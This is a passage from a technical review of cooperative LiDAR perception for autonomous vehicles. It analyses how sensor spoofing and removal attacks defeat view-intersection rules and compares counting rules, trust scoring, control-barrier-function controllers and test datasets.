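- Any part of the obstacle that no other object blocks lies in the obstacle's own area, by Lemma 1.
- Any part behind another obstacle lies in that obstacle's area.
- A phantom has no real outline to lose.
- In a removal attack, the false points are between the sensor and the obstacle, so the obstacle lies in their shadow.
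- The laser still hits an adversarial object, so its points produce an area in the usual way.

The paper's formula counts only areas from detected boxes, but in a removal attack the false points lie outside every box. Software that follows the formula could therefore break this guarantee unless it also includes the area around the leftover points.

The paper also replaces the exact intersection with the convex hull of the scan points inside it. In the removal example, the only points in the intersection are the neighbour's, on the far side of the pedestrian. If the pedestrian is half a metre deep, a hull around those points plus a 0.19-metre margin leaves out about 0.3 metres of the near side, which the ego vehicle is approaching. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this approximation. Intersecting the polygons directly avoids the problem and takes little time, since the polygon checks in CAD, the map-comparison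 defence by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, take about 15 milliseconds.

### When a scan loses points

Theorem 1 assumes that faults only add points. If a fault removes points and puts none in their place, the scan has no occupied area there.

The removal attack by Cao and colleagues has this effect. In one outdoor test, a pedestrian walked past a stationary LiDAR, 4 metres in front of it. For the roughly 17 seconds the pedestrian was in the attacked sector, the scan contained none of their points. In the street example, the same attack would leave the ego vehicle with no occupied area at (20, 0). The neighbour would still record the pedestrian correctly, but its area would have nothing to intersect with, so the rule would erase the pedestrian.

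The ego vehicle's own correct detection also disappears from the unsafe region if the neighbour's scan loses the pedestrian, or if a dishonest neighbour reports open road. Sharing data then makes the ego vehicle less safe than it would be using only its own data.

Removal by scattering can also break the guarantee, even though it leaves false points. Of the 85 pulses aimed at the pedestrian, about 11 produce points in front of the pedestrian, as estimated earlier, and about 45 produce points behind. The points behind create an occupied area that starts too far away. The points in front may still cover the pedestrian, but the system needs a filter that ignores small clusters in rain, and that filter could delete them.

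An attacker can remove objects from a LiDAR point cloud without a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* describes mirrors that can hide objects as well as add them, so excluding removal from the threat model is hard to justify.

### Counting the views

A safer rule tolerates a limited number of wrong views, whatever the error. A view is one vehicle's or roadside unit's measurement of a particular place. When at most f of the views covering a place are wrong, the rule is to declare it clear only if more than f views show it free.

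This never erases a real obstacle. If f + 1 views show a place free and at most f are wrong, at least one of them is right, so the place is free.

The rule also has to clear ground that really is free. At least n − f views are then correct and show it free. The rule needs f + 1 such views, so clearing is guaranteed if

n − f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 2f + 1

If one view may be wrong, the rule therefore needs three views, and if two may be wrong, it needs five. No other rule based on the same reports can work with fewer, because with 2f views, f could show an obstacle and the other f free ground, and either half could be wrong. Fault identification required the same number earlier, for the same reason.

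Two vehicles cannot safely clear a phantom obstacle when one of them may be wrong. The rule requires two views that show the space as free, but only the neighbour's does, so the vehicle that sees the phantom must keep avoiding that space.

Fewer views are needed if one kind of error is impossible. Suppose at most r views can wrongly show a place as free and at most a views can wrongly show it as occupied. More than r free views are enough to clear the place, and a place that is actually free will always be cleared if there are n ≥ a + r + 1 views. In the 2023 rule, r = 0 and a = 1, so one free view clears the place and two views are enough to guarantee that a free place is cleared.

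Requiring ground returns from the disputed place helps justify r = 0, because a scan with a gap there no longer counts as showing free ground. This doesn't help against a neighbour that fabricates road points, or against a large pose error that puts real road points in the wrong place. It can also fail with a vertical mirror, because the reflected road appears at ground level behind the mirror, where a hidden obstacle may stand. A single neighbour with ground returns can reasonably clear a phantom only if it is well aligned and can be trusted to be honest.

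The table below shows how the street example changes when a third vehicle, in a side street, has a clear view of both x = 12 and x = 20. The last column allows for one wrong view.

| What happens | Intersection of two views | Union of two views | Counting with three views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle records a phantom | Clears it | Keeps it | Clears it |
| False points hide the pedestrian from the ego vehicle | Keeps the pedestrian, clears the false points | Keeps both | Keeps the pedestrian, clears the false points |
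| Ego vehicle's scan loses the pedestrian | Erases the pedestrian | Keeps the pedestrian | Keeps the pedestrian |
| Neighbour's data omit the pedestrian | Erases the pedestrian | Keeps the pedestrian | Keeps the pedestrian |

The union marks a place as unsafe if either vehicle records it as occupied. This keeps every real obstacle that either vehicle records, but it cannot remove false ones.

Three views of the same spot may be hard to get. Liu and colleagues tested SABER, their trust-scoring defence, on simulated cases in which an object was either removed or added. Only three vehicles were involved in 218 of the 341 removal cases and 203 of the 347 addition cases, so all three would have to see the disputed spot. For added objects, the researchers chose spots visible to the attacker and at least two honest vehicles, so those cases had at least three views by design.

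The limit f on the number of wrong views also has to cover errors with a shared cause, such as a mirror. If more than f views show free ground and more than f show an obstacle, more than f of the views must be wrong, and the vehicle should treat the place as unsafe.

### Missed obstacles and needless braking

The rules differ in how often they erase real obstacles and how often they mark a clear road as blocked. Suppose each view has a 1% chance of missing a real obstacle and a 1% chance of showing one on clear ground, and that these errors are independent.

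| Rule | Views | Free views needed to clear a place | Real obstacle erased | Clear road blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle alone | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Intersection | 2 | 1 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Union | 2 | 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Intersection | 3 | 1 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Union | 3 | 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| Counting, one error allowed | 3 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two views, counting gives the same result as the union. With three, it improves on a single vehicle in both respects. Under the intersection rule, each added neighbour makes the system more likely to erase a real obstacle. With five views, the risk is 4.9%, almost five times that of the ego vehicle alone. These figures apply only to ordinary faults, because attacks are not independent random errors.

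When vehicles share finished bounding boxes, the merged list is effectively a union, because it keeps every object that any vehicle reports. In an experiment by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, attackers on such a system succeeded in adding an object in 98.7% of trials but in removing one in only 0.3%.

The two errors also have different consequences. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, but a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian can hit them without braking. In simulated drives with the Apollo software, Cao and colleagues found that a vehicle could fail to stop in time even when an attack hid the obstacle for only 40% of the journey.

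A cautious system should therefore add an obstacle immediately but clear one only after several consistent sweeps. At 60 km/h, a vehicle travels 5 metres while waiting for three sweeps. The wait filters out brief errors, but not a persistent attack.

### How unknown ground should count

A view that has not measured a place should count neither for nor against an obstacle there. It also doesn't count towards n.

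The 2023 rule treats shadows correctly because they are part of the occupied area, but it treats everything outside an occupied area as free, including gaps, dead sectors and the neighbour's own car. The neighbour's LiDAR does not record the car it is mounted on as an obstacle, so the ego vehicle's correct detection of that car overlaps no area the neighbour marks as occupied. Applied literally, the rule would remove that car, so the software has to mark each sender's own outline as occupied.

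The azimuth check by Cao and colleagues finds gaps in a point cloud by looking for missing returns across more than one degree. This gives the direction and width of the affected sector, which the software can then mark as unknown. The check took 7.9 milliseconds per scan on a server.

Scattering fills a sector with noise instead of leaving a gap. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) puts the sector's width at 80 degrees, which out to 50 metres makes about 1,700 square metres of unknown ground.

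A jammed LiDAR may be able to recover some of the points it lost. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the full light signal that the LiDAR records before reducing it to points. An attacker's pulses look the same in all receivers that measure at the same moment, while true echoes differ with the objects they hit. A neural network uses this difference to mask the false pulses. In real attacks, the method restored 92% of hidden vehicles when the LiDAR was stationary and 73% when it was moving. The restored points can count as measurements because they are peaks in the recorded signal, not predictions of the scene. But over a quarter of the hidden vehicles stayed missing in the driving tests, so ground without restored points should still be treated as unknown.

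The counting rule, applied strictly with f = 1, would stop a vehicle that has no neighbours, because one view would never be enough to mark road as clear. A workable compromise is to apply the rule only where a vehicle reports an obstacle. Elsewhere, the ego vehicle can rely on its own ground returns, with the same risk as a vehicle that shares no data. Its camera or radar could provide another view.

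When only one neighbour sees a patch of ground, such as the road behind a parked lorry, and reports it as free, CAD accepts the report unless another map contradicts it. If that neighbour might be dishonest, the ego vehicle should treat the ground as unknown and approach at a speed that lets it stop before entering.

### Weighting detections instead

Redmill and Srinivasan (2025), in *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning*, take a different approach. Their study at Ohio State University, funded by the US Department of Transportation, combines finished boxes instead of areas of ground. Each vehicle sends its boxes with an estimate of their uncertainty. When several boxes match, the ego vehicle averages each coordinate with the weights

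wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation that vehicle i gives for that coordinate. Suppose the ego vehicle places a pedestrian 20.0 metres ahead with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and a neighbour gives 20.6 metres with 0.4 metres. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the merged position is 20.12 metres.

When merging boxes, the method takes the heading from the most confident one instead of averaging the headings. LiDAR detectors often confuse the front and back of a car, so two opposite headings could average to a sideways one. The method also draws an ellipse around each merged box to represent its uncertainty, and discards the box if more than 40% of the ellipse lies outside the box.

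The table shows average precision on V2V4Real, the dataset recorded by two real vehicles.

| Method | All distances, 50% overlap | All distances, 70% overlap | Within 30 m, 70% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study's detector, no sharing | 48.2 | 32.2 | 51.7 |
| Standard late fusion | 55.0 | 26.7 | 36.8 |
| Early fusion | 59.7 | 32.1 | 46.3 |
| Weighted boxes with filter | 70.2 | 39.7 | 46.6 |

Part of the advantage over the other fusion methods comes from a better detector, since the detector those methods used scored only 39.8 at 50% overlap without sharing. Weighting still added 22 points to the study's own detector. Within 30 metres, however, sharing lowered precision at the stricter overlap threshold from 51.7 to 46.6. A less accurate neighbour can pull the box around a nearby object away from its true position.

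Weighting can correct an object's position but can't determine whether the object exists. A phantom reported by one vehicle matches no other box, so it keeps its full weight. An attacker can also avoid the filter by claiming a small uncertainty. Redmill and Srinivasan therefore check the senders before merging their boxes. Each vehicle also sends a polygon of the ground it sees as free. If one vehicle's box lies on ground that another shows as free, the software looks for a matching detection. If it finds none, it lowers the sender's trust score. Boxes that overlap the connected vehicles are exempt, which avoids erasing the neighbour's car.

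Scores start at 0.7, and the system permanently excludes a vehicle whose score falls below 0.5. The ego vehicle's score is always 1, so the method does not protect against spoofing of the ego vehicle's own LiDAR.

In a simulated T-junction, an attacker reported a false car behind a real one, out of the ego vehicle's sight. The check first found a contradiction after about 6.3 seconds and excluded the attacker at about 7 seconds. With the threshold at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the attacker stayed in the network longer. The attacker's score rose for a while because the real car blocked an honest vehicle's view of the disputed ground. The check also sometimes lowered honest vehicles' scores, probably because of detection errors in the busy junction.

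The researchers also gave one vehicle a wrong pose. The check usually missed errors below 0.4 metres and 10 degrees. The comparison of free ground was often inconclusive with one honest and one faulty vehicle, because neither could be assumed correct.

Redmill and Srinivasan conclude that one honest vehicle is enough to expose an added object, but that reliably detecting a removed one would take at least two with overlapping views. This agrees with the counting rule, which requires only one view showing the region as free if removal is impossible, but three views if one vehicle may hide objects. Two honest vehicles and the dishonest one provide those three.

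The study forms the region the vehicle must avoid by enclosing each merged box in an ellipse and adding a margin for uncertainty. The margin is approximately zσ, where σ is the standard deviation and z depends on the accepted risk of collision. When σ is 0.2 metres, the margin is 0.26 metres for a 10% risk and 0.62 metres for a 0.1% risk. The region includes only detected objects, so it leaves out ground that no vehicle has observed.

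In the final test, the ego vehicle turned right at a crossing where a stopped car was hidden from its view. An attacker reported a second, false car beyond the real one. The attacker's trust score rose at first because the attacker was the only connected vehicle in range and nothing contradicted its report. The score fell once an honest vehicle came into range, and the system excluded the attacker before the ego vehicle reached the crossing. If the honest vehicle had arrived later, the ego vehicle would have had to plan its turn around the false car.

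## Keeping the vehicle out of the unsafe region

Once the ego vehicle has identified an unsafe region, it must avoid that region while following its lane. The controller designed by Zhang, Li and colleagues combines two standard tools. A control barrier function limits how fast the vehicle may approach the region, and model predictive control chooses the speed and steering by planning a short way ahead.

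### The vehicle model

To plan ahead, the controller has to predict where each input will take the vehicle. The 2023 system uses the kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. The state consists of the heading φ and the position (x, y) of the middle of the front axle. The inputs are the speed v and the steering angle ψ. With wheelbase l and time step dt, the model is

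φ(t+1) = φ(t) + dt · (v / l) · sin ψ
x(t+1) = x(t) + dt · v · cos(φ(t) + ψ)
y(t+1) = y(t) + dt · v · sin(φ(t) + ψ)

For example, a car with a wheelbase of 2.9 metres travels at 10 m/s and holds its front wheels at 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. After one second, it has turned by 10 degrees and moved 1.4 metres sideways.

The model assumes that the wheels roll without sliding, which is reasonable in gentle driving but not in a hard swerve on a wet road. It also treats speed as an input, as if the car could slow from 10 m/s to 2 m/s in a single step.

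### Turning the region into one number

The unsafe region is a polygon, or several polygons. As with the occupied areas, each edge l has a function hₗ(p) = aₗ·p + bₗ that is positive only on the outer side of the edge. A point is outside the polygon if at least one of these values is positive, so the barrier value is the largest of them:

h(p) = max(h₁(p), h₂(p), …)

In the earlier street example, the two scans left a patch about 0.9 metres wide and 0.4 metres deep around the pedestrian. Suppose it runs from x = 19.8 to 20.2 and from y = −0.45 to 0.45. With aₗ scaled to length 1, the four edge functions are 19.8 − x, x − 20.2, y − 0.45 and −0.45 − y. At the ego vehicle's position, (0, 0), the largest is 19.8, the distance to the near edge. Diagonally off a corner, h underestimates the distance, which is an error on the safe side.

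These values apply to one point on the front axle, but the whole car has to stay out of the region. For a car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, with 0.9 metres of bodywork ahead of the axle, the region should grow by 0.9 metres on the near, left and right sides. It should grow by 3.6 metres on the far side, so that the car doesn't steer back before its rear has passed. The 2023 paper widens the region for measurement noise and point spacing, but does not describe an allowance for the car's size.

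### The barrier condition

At each step, the controller must choose an input that satisfies

h(t+1) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(t), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

In one step, the vehicle may use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining distance h to the unsafe region. If h starts positive and this limit always holds, h after n steps is at least (1 − γ)ⁿ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the same guarantee and notes that a smaller γ keeps the vehicle farther from the boundary.

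The guarantee holds only at the moments when the controller checks h. A car at 60 km/h moves half a metre in 0.03 seconds, so in principle it could cross the 0.4-metre patch between two checks, with h positive at both. Enlarging the region to account for the car's size also removes this problem, because the patch becomes almost 5 metres deep.

### How hard the vehicle must brake

The effect of γ is easiest to see on a straight road. Let s be the gap to the region. In one step the gap shrinks by v·dt, so the condition becomes s − v·dt ≥ (1 − γ)·s, or

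v ≤ k·s, where k = γ / dt

The permitted speed is proportional to the gap. A vehicle that follows this limit loses a fraction γ of its speed in each step, so it brakes at a rate of k·v.

| k (per second) | γ for dt = 0.03 s | Gap that permits 10 m/s | Braking needed at 10 m/s | Gap that permits 60 km/h | Braking needed at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0075 | 40 m | 2.5 m/s² | 67 m | 4.2 m/s² |
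| 0.5 | 0.015 | 20 m | 5 m/s² | 33 m | 8.3 m/s² |
| 1 | 0.03 | 10 m | 10 m/s² | 17 m | 16.7 m/s² |

Most cars cannot brake at 10 m/s², so k = 1 is already too high at 10 m/s. The barrier condition would permit that speed but then require the car to brake harder than it can.

If the brakes can deliver a deceleration a, k should be at most a / v. With a = 7 m/s², a car at 60 km/h needs k ≤ 0.42 and must start slowing at least 40 metres before the region, although full braking from that speed takes only 20 metres. With the largest allowed k, the car starts slowing at a distance of v²/a, which is twice the full braking distance of v²/(2a) at any speed.

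A low k also slows the car when it only needs to drive past an obstacle. Suppose the point on the axle will pass 1.5 metres to the side of the rectangular region. The near edge gives the largest value until the gap ahead shrinks to 1.5 metres, so that gap limits the speed. With k = 0.5, the car would slow to 0.75 m/s before the side edge gave the largest value instead. Replacing h with the exact distance to the region would raise the lowest speed to only 1.5 m/s.

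### The predictive controller

The barrier condition rules out some inputs, and model predictive control chooses among the rest. At each step, the 2023 controller looks for the sequence of T inputs with the lowest cost:

(x_T − x_r)ᵀ F (x_T − x_r) + Σ [ (x_t − x_r)ᵀ Q (x_t − x_r) + u_tᵀ R u_t ]

Here x_t is the predicted state, x_r is the reference on the lane's midline, and u_t contains the speed and steering angle. The matrices F and Q set the penalties for deviating from the reference at the end of the plan and along the way, respectively, and R sets the penalty for large inputs. The plan must follow the vehicle model, stay within the limits on states and inputs, and satisfy the barrier condition for every unsafe polygon. The vehicle carries out the first input, then solves the problem again from its new state.

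As printed, the barrier condition applies only to the first step of the plan, so later steps may enter the unsafe region. *BarrierFormer* (2026) calls such one-step checks myopic. A vehicle can satisfy the condition at every step and still reach a state where no input satisfies it.

*Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (Dokania and Nakka, 2026) requires every predicted position to be outside the obstacles and the plan to end in a state from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. For a car facing stationary obstacles, that final state could be a standstill outside the unsafe region.

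The proof shows that if the first planning problem has a solution, so do all later ones. After the vehicle carries out the first input, the rest of the old plan still avoids the obstacles and ends in a safe state. Adding one more input that keeps the vehicle safe, such as staying stopped, gives a valid plan for the next step.

This design also keeps the vehicle from crawling past obstacles, because the barrier applies only at the end of the plan. In simulations of a simple steered vehicle, it reduced the number of states without a solution by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7. But the plan must be long enough to reach the final state. Stopping from 60 km/h at 7 m/s² takes 2.4 seconds, or 80 steps of 0.03 seconds. The proof also assumes an exact vehicle model, a known state and unchanging obstacles.

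### When the region changes between steps

The 2023 system adds a new unsafe region to the barrier condition at the next step. With a 10 Hz LiDAR, this would happen about once every three control steps. The proof that h stays positive applies to a fixed region, but a new region can change h immediately.

If the unsafe region shrinks, h rises and the vehicle may speed up. This is safe as long as the comparison correctly removed that ground from the region.

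If the unsafe region moves closer, h can fall faster than the vehicle can slow down. Suppose the gap drops from 20 to 5 metres because a neighbour's scan confirms an obstacle. With k = 0.5, the permitted speed falls from 10 to 2.5 m/s. Slowing that much in one 0.03-second step would take a deceleration of 250 m/s².

If the new region includes the vehicle's own position, h becomes negative. The condition then requires h to rise in every step, so standing still violates it. The controller would have to drive the vehicle out of the region, even if stopping were safer.

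Moving obstacles cause the same problem more steadily. If an obstacle approaches at speed w, the gap shrinks by (v + w)·dt, and the permitted speed becomes k·s − w. With k = 0.5, a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s lowers the limit at 20 metres from 10 to 8.5 m/s, and another car approaching at 15 m/s lowers the limit at 30 metres to zero. The 2023 condition has no term for w, so the controller accounts for the movement only when a new region arrives.

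### When the brakes limit the vehicle

In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) show what changes when the controller sets acceleration instead of speed. In their example, an object moves along a line towards a wall and should stay at least 2 metres from it. A standard barrier function always prevents a collision when the controller can set the speed directly, but they call direct speed control unrealistic for mechanical systems.

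When the input is acceleration, the usual method adds a second condition that limits the approach speed according to the distance. The guarantee holds only if the object meets both conditions at the start. Moon and colleagues started the object at 25 m/s towards a wall from four positions. It hit the wall from 1 metre and 4 metres away, although the simulation placed no limit on acceleration. In the 4-metre case, the object started beyond its 2-metre safety distance but was already moving too fast to meet the second condition.

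For a car, a better barrier value is the gap left after an emergency stop:

h = s − v·τ − v² / (2a)

where τ is the delay before full braking. If h is positive, the car can still stop in time. With a = 7 m/s² and τ = 0.3 seconds for the data to arrive, the check to run and the brakes to respond, a car at 60 km/h needs 25 metres. If an unsafe region appears 15 metres ahead, the car will still be travelling at about 42 km/h when it reaches the edge. No choice of γ can prevent that. The car has to steer around the region, or must already have been driving more slowly.

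Delays within the car itself have a similar effect, because a control input that acts late cannot make the next step satisfy a condition. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) develops a barrier function for systems whose models omit input delays or input dynamics.

### The CARLA driving run

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the controller once in CARLA, with a time step of 0.03 seconds and one static unsafe region bounded by 14 edges. The car started from rest and reached a goal 9.5 metres away without entering the region.

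The run shows that the software can find a path around a polygon, but it gives little evidence about braking. A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² for half that distance reaches only about 19 km/h and can stop from that speed in 2 metres. The region never changed during the run, and no other object moved. The paper gives neither γ nor the planning horizon, so readers cannot work out how hard the barrier would have made the car brake.

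The run also used a simplified linear model whose inputs are changes in velocity. Some of its coefficients look like misprints. For example, a speed change spread evenly over 0.03 seconds should move the car by 0.015 metres for each metre per second of change, but the paper's coefficient is 0.0045.

Even with the correct value, a one-step condition on position is a poor fit for this model because it detects a problem too late for the brakes to fix it. If the car's current speed would break the condition by one centimetre, correcting it within the step takes a speed change of 0.67 m/s, or a deceleration of 22 m/s².

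### When the vehicle's own position is wrong

The 2023 controller assumes the vehicle's position is known. The 2022 method by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues instead handles faults or attacks that corrupt the position estimate when the obstacles are on a stored map. It compares the LiDAR scan with the scan expected at each estimated position, and can leave out a spoofed sector.

The method keeps several position estimates, each from a different set of sensors. The ordinary controller computes an input for each estimate, and the method then proceeds in three stages:

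1. Look for one input that is close enough to all of these.
2. If there is none, compare the estimates with the LiDAR scan, discard those that conflict with it, and try again.
3. If there is still none, discard the estimate whose sensors differ most from their predicted readings, and repeat until an input exists.

A barrier certificate then bounds the risk. This is a function B that is never negative, is at most b at the start, and is at least 1 everywhere unsafe. Its expected value may rise by at most c per step. After T steps, the expected value is at most b + cT, so the probability that B has reached 1 by then is at most the same amount. The vehicle therefore stays safe throughout with probability at least

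1 − b − cT

If b = 0.01 and c = 0.00001, the bound is 97% for one minute of 0.03-second steps. It falls to zero after about 50 minutes, so it is useful for a short manoeuvre but not for a long drive.

The test used a simulated delivery drone with a LiDAR and two inertial navigation units. One unit's position was shifted by 20 metres, and a second scenario also added a false obstacle to the LiDAR scan. The method rejected the faulty unit in both scenarios, and the drone avoided every obstacle. The comparison controller entered the unsafe area, but it relied entirely on the faulty unit, so almost any check would have done better.

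The 2022 method could supply a checked position and the 2023 method could supply the unsafe region, but no published test combines them. The 2022 method also needs a map, and handling moving obstacles was left to future work. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) addresses spoofed sensors in flight control.

### Barriers for uncertain measurements

Even a healthy position estimate has some error. One solution is to subtract an error bound e from the gap s, which lowers the permitted speed to k·(s − e). With the 46-centimetre margin calculated earlier for 20 metres, the limit at k = 0.5 falls from 10 to 9.8 m/s. The correction is small at that distance but matters more close to the obstacle.

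*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) divides recent methods into two groups. Point-based methods check the barrier at the estimated state and add a safety term, which may be too small when the error is large. Set-based methods look for one input that is safe for every state the vehicle could be in. If the obstacle is straight ahead and the vehicle could be slightly to either side, it should steer left from some of those states and right from others, so it hesitates.

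DMR-CBF compromises by using the worst possible state for the part of the barrier condition that doesn't depend on the control input, and the estimated state for the part that does. In NMR-CBF, a neural network learns the safety term instead. The table shows results for a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle half a metre wide, with 1,000 runs for each method and error level.

| Method | Collisions, error level 0.1 | Collisions, error level 0.3 | Failed to arrive in time, error level 0.3 | Computing time per step |
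|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Point-based, adaptive | 0% | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Set-based | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

Rober and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot collided in three of ten trials with a standard barrier and in none with NMR-CBF. The learned version has no formal guarantee. Both new methods need a known bound on the error, so a spoofer that shifts the position estimate beyond that bound would defeat them.

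*Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities instead of a fixed bound. Its barrier uses the vehicle's estimated position and the uncertainty in that estimate to keep the vehicle on the safe side of a line with a chosen probability. The safety margin is based on the average of the worst cases. For a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and a risk of 0.1%, the margin is 0.67 metres, slightly more than the 0.62 metres that the risk level alone requires.

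The method also lets the noise vary with the vehicle's state. This suits shared LiDAR data because a heading error shifts distant points more than near ones. In simulated path-following, about 14% of runs failed when the filter assumed constant noise, and none failed when it used the correct noise model. A new measurement can suddenly move the estimate outside the safe set, much as a new scan can change the unsafe region. An extra margin makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

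Of these methods, the one in *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the cooperative road vehicle setting. It merges estimates of an obstacle's position from LiDAR, camera and V2X messages, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A predictive controller proposes an input, and a barrier based on the average of the worst cases changes that input as little as possible to keep the vehicle out of the unsafe region. The system avoided a moving obstacle in a test on a full-scale vehicle, and the researchers also simulated each of three conditions 100 times.

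| Condition | Standard barrier | Merged position only | Merged position and risk-based barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 100% safe | 90% | 100% |
| Satellite positioning error of 0.5 m | 67% | 75% | 97% |
| The same, with V2X positions also shifted by 1 m | 92% | 90% | 100% |

The risk-based barrier was at least as safe as the others in every condition. The standard barrier did better in the third condition than in the second, although its data were worse. The shift may have moved the estimated obstacle in a helpful direction by chance, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

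The merged position, like the weighted boxes described earlier, cannot show whether an object exists, because the method assumes that all three sources track the same real object. A V2X report that is wrong by 10 metres would also move the merged position by 2 metres.

### When no safe input exists

The optimisation can fail because a region appears too late or because two regions leave no room between them. Chang and colleagues exclude late detections and suddenly appearing obstacles from their study as rare and extreme, but these are the cases that a fault check can create. The vehicle needs a fallback that doesn't depend on finding a new solution:

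1. Relax the barrier condition. An earlier design that Dokania and Nakka describe changes it to h(t+1) ≥ ω·(1 − γ)·h(t), where the controller may choose any ω ≥ 0 at a cost. With ω = 0, the vehicle only has to be outside the region at the next step. A value slightly above 1 lets it stand still in a region that has just appeared around it.
2. If there is still no solution, follow the rest of the last valid plan, provided that it ends in a stop and avoids the new region.
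3. Otherwise, brake as hard as possible and steer only towards ground that the vehicle has measured as free.

The relaxed condition should distinguish between kinds of unsafe region. Moon and colleagues propose two boundaries, an outer one that the vehicle should respect and an inner one it must never cross. The correction grows without limit near the inner boundary. In their simulation, this prevented both collisions described earlier, but only with accelerations no car can produce. Stopping from 25 m/s within 1 metre requires a deceleration of more than 300 m/s².

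Two boundaries are still useful for a car. The inner boundary could enclose obstacles that a sensor has measured, and the outer one could add margins and unverified ground. If the car could not stay outside both, it would then enter a LiDAR shadow rather than hit a pedestrian.

### When a neighbour drops out

Losing a neighbour's data can also enlarge the unsafe region. Suppose the ego vehicle's scan contains a phantom 12 metres ahead, and a trusted neighbour has shown that the road there is clear. If the neighbour's messages stop, the phantom's location counts as unsafe again. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the car can stop in about 10 metres, including the 0.3-second delay. At 60 km/h, it cannot stop within 12 metres and will brake hard for an obstacle that does not exist.

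Late messages have the same effect. In the C-V2X measurements described earlier, compressed features from three neighbours took 893 milliseconds to arrive. A car at 60 km/h travels 15 metres in that time. Chang and colleagues do not model lost messages, but suggest adjusting each source's weight according to its availability.

A cautious system would keep a reported obstacle until a current scan shows that the place is free, and would widen the area around it in case the obstacle has moved. An area reported as free should shrink with age, because other cars may enter it. If they could enter at 15 m/s, a report that the ground is clear for 5 metres around the disputed place would expire after a third of a second.

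Without neighbours, the vehicle should drive slowly enough to stop within the ground it has measured as free. If that ground extends d metres ahead, the highest safe speed is

v = a · (√(τ² + 2d/a) − τ)

With the same braking and delay as before, this gives 36 km/h for 10 metres of free ground, 53 km/h for 20 metres and 88 km/h for 50 metres. These speeds account only for stationary obstacles.

The vehicle could also apply a barrier directly to its LiDAR distances, as *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) does. The barrier value is the shortest measured distance minus a safety distance. This requires no data from neighbouring vehicles, but the guarantee applies only to the surroundings as measured at that moment. If a removal attack has deleted a pedestrian's points, the barrier value does not account for the pedestrian.

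*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tests three simpler safeguards that leave the perception software unchanged. The controller waits until a detection persists before it brakes hard, limits sudden changes in braking, and slows down when perception becomes unstable. Slowing down suits a vehicle that has just lost its neighbours' data. The other two safeguards reduce needless braking but increase the stopping distance for a real obstacle. At 60 km/h, building up the brake force over half a second adds about 4 metres to the 5 metres already calculated for a wait of three sweeps.

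Braking gently during the wait recovers some of that distance. Braking at 3 m/s² for 0.3 seconds slows the car by only 3 km/h if the alarm is false, and shortens its stopping distance by about 2 metres if the obstacle is real.

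## Testing the whole system

A fault check can do well on recorded scans and still fail on the road, for example because its alarms come too late for the vehicle to brake. Anyone approving such a system needs test data that contain the relevant faults, and measures that distinguish detecting a fault from responding to it safely.

### What the test beds can show

| Test bed | Contents | Suited to testing | Not suited to testing |
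|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | 11,464 simulated frames, 2 to 7 connected vehicles per scenario | Methods that need exact true positions for scoring | Real sensor noise, bad weather |
| Adv-OPV2V | 300 cases with an added object and 300 with a removed one, 10 frames each, 3 to 5 vehicles | False data from one participant | Roadside spoofing, sensor faults, long attacks |
| Adv-MCity | 8 scenarios with three instrumented cars on a closed track | Real LiDAR, positioning and radio delays | Error rates, because it has so few cases |
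| V2X-Real | Road recordings from vehicles and roadside units | Disagreement between honest scans | How traffic reacts to the ego vehicle |
| DAIR-V2X | About 9,000 paired frames from a car and a roadside unit | Sensors that differ (40 and 300 scan lines) | Any rule that needs three LiDAR views |

Most published results use OPV2V, a dataset made with the CARLA driving simulator. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, count more than 70 scenarios and 232,913 labelled vehicles in it. Zhang, Zhang and Mao, who developed the PoseGuard defence, report a range of two to five connected vehicles instead of two to seven. The original dataset has no pedestrians or cyclists to detect, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues had to change the simulation and retrain the detectors to test them.

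Adv-OPV2V was built from OPV2V to test CAD. It has 600 one-second cases, ten minutes in total, and the attacker's target is always within 30 metres of the victim, where a mistake could matter. According to the CAD paper's introduction, its two datasets together cover only 211 traffic scenarios, which suggests that many cases reuse the same scene. Even if all 300 cases with an added object were independent, the 95% confidence interval for CAD's 83.8% detection rate on them would be about 80% to 88%.

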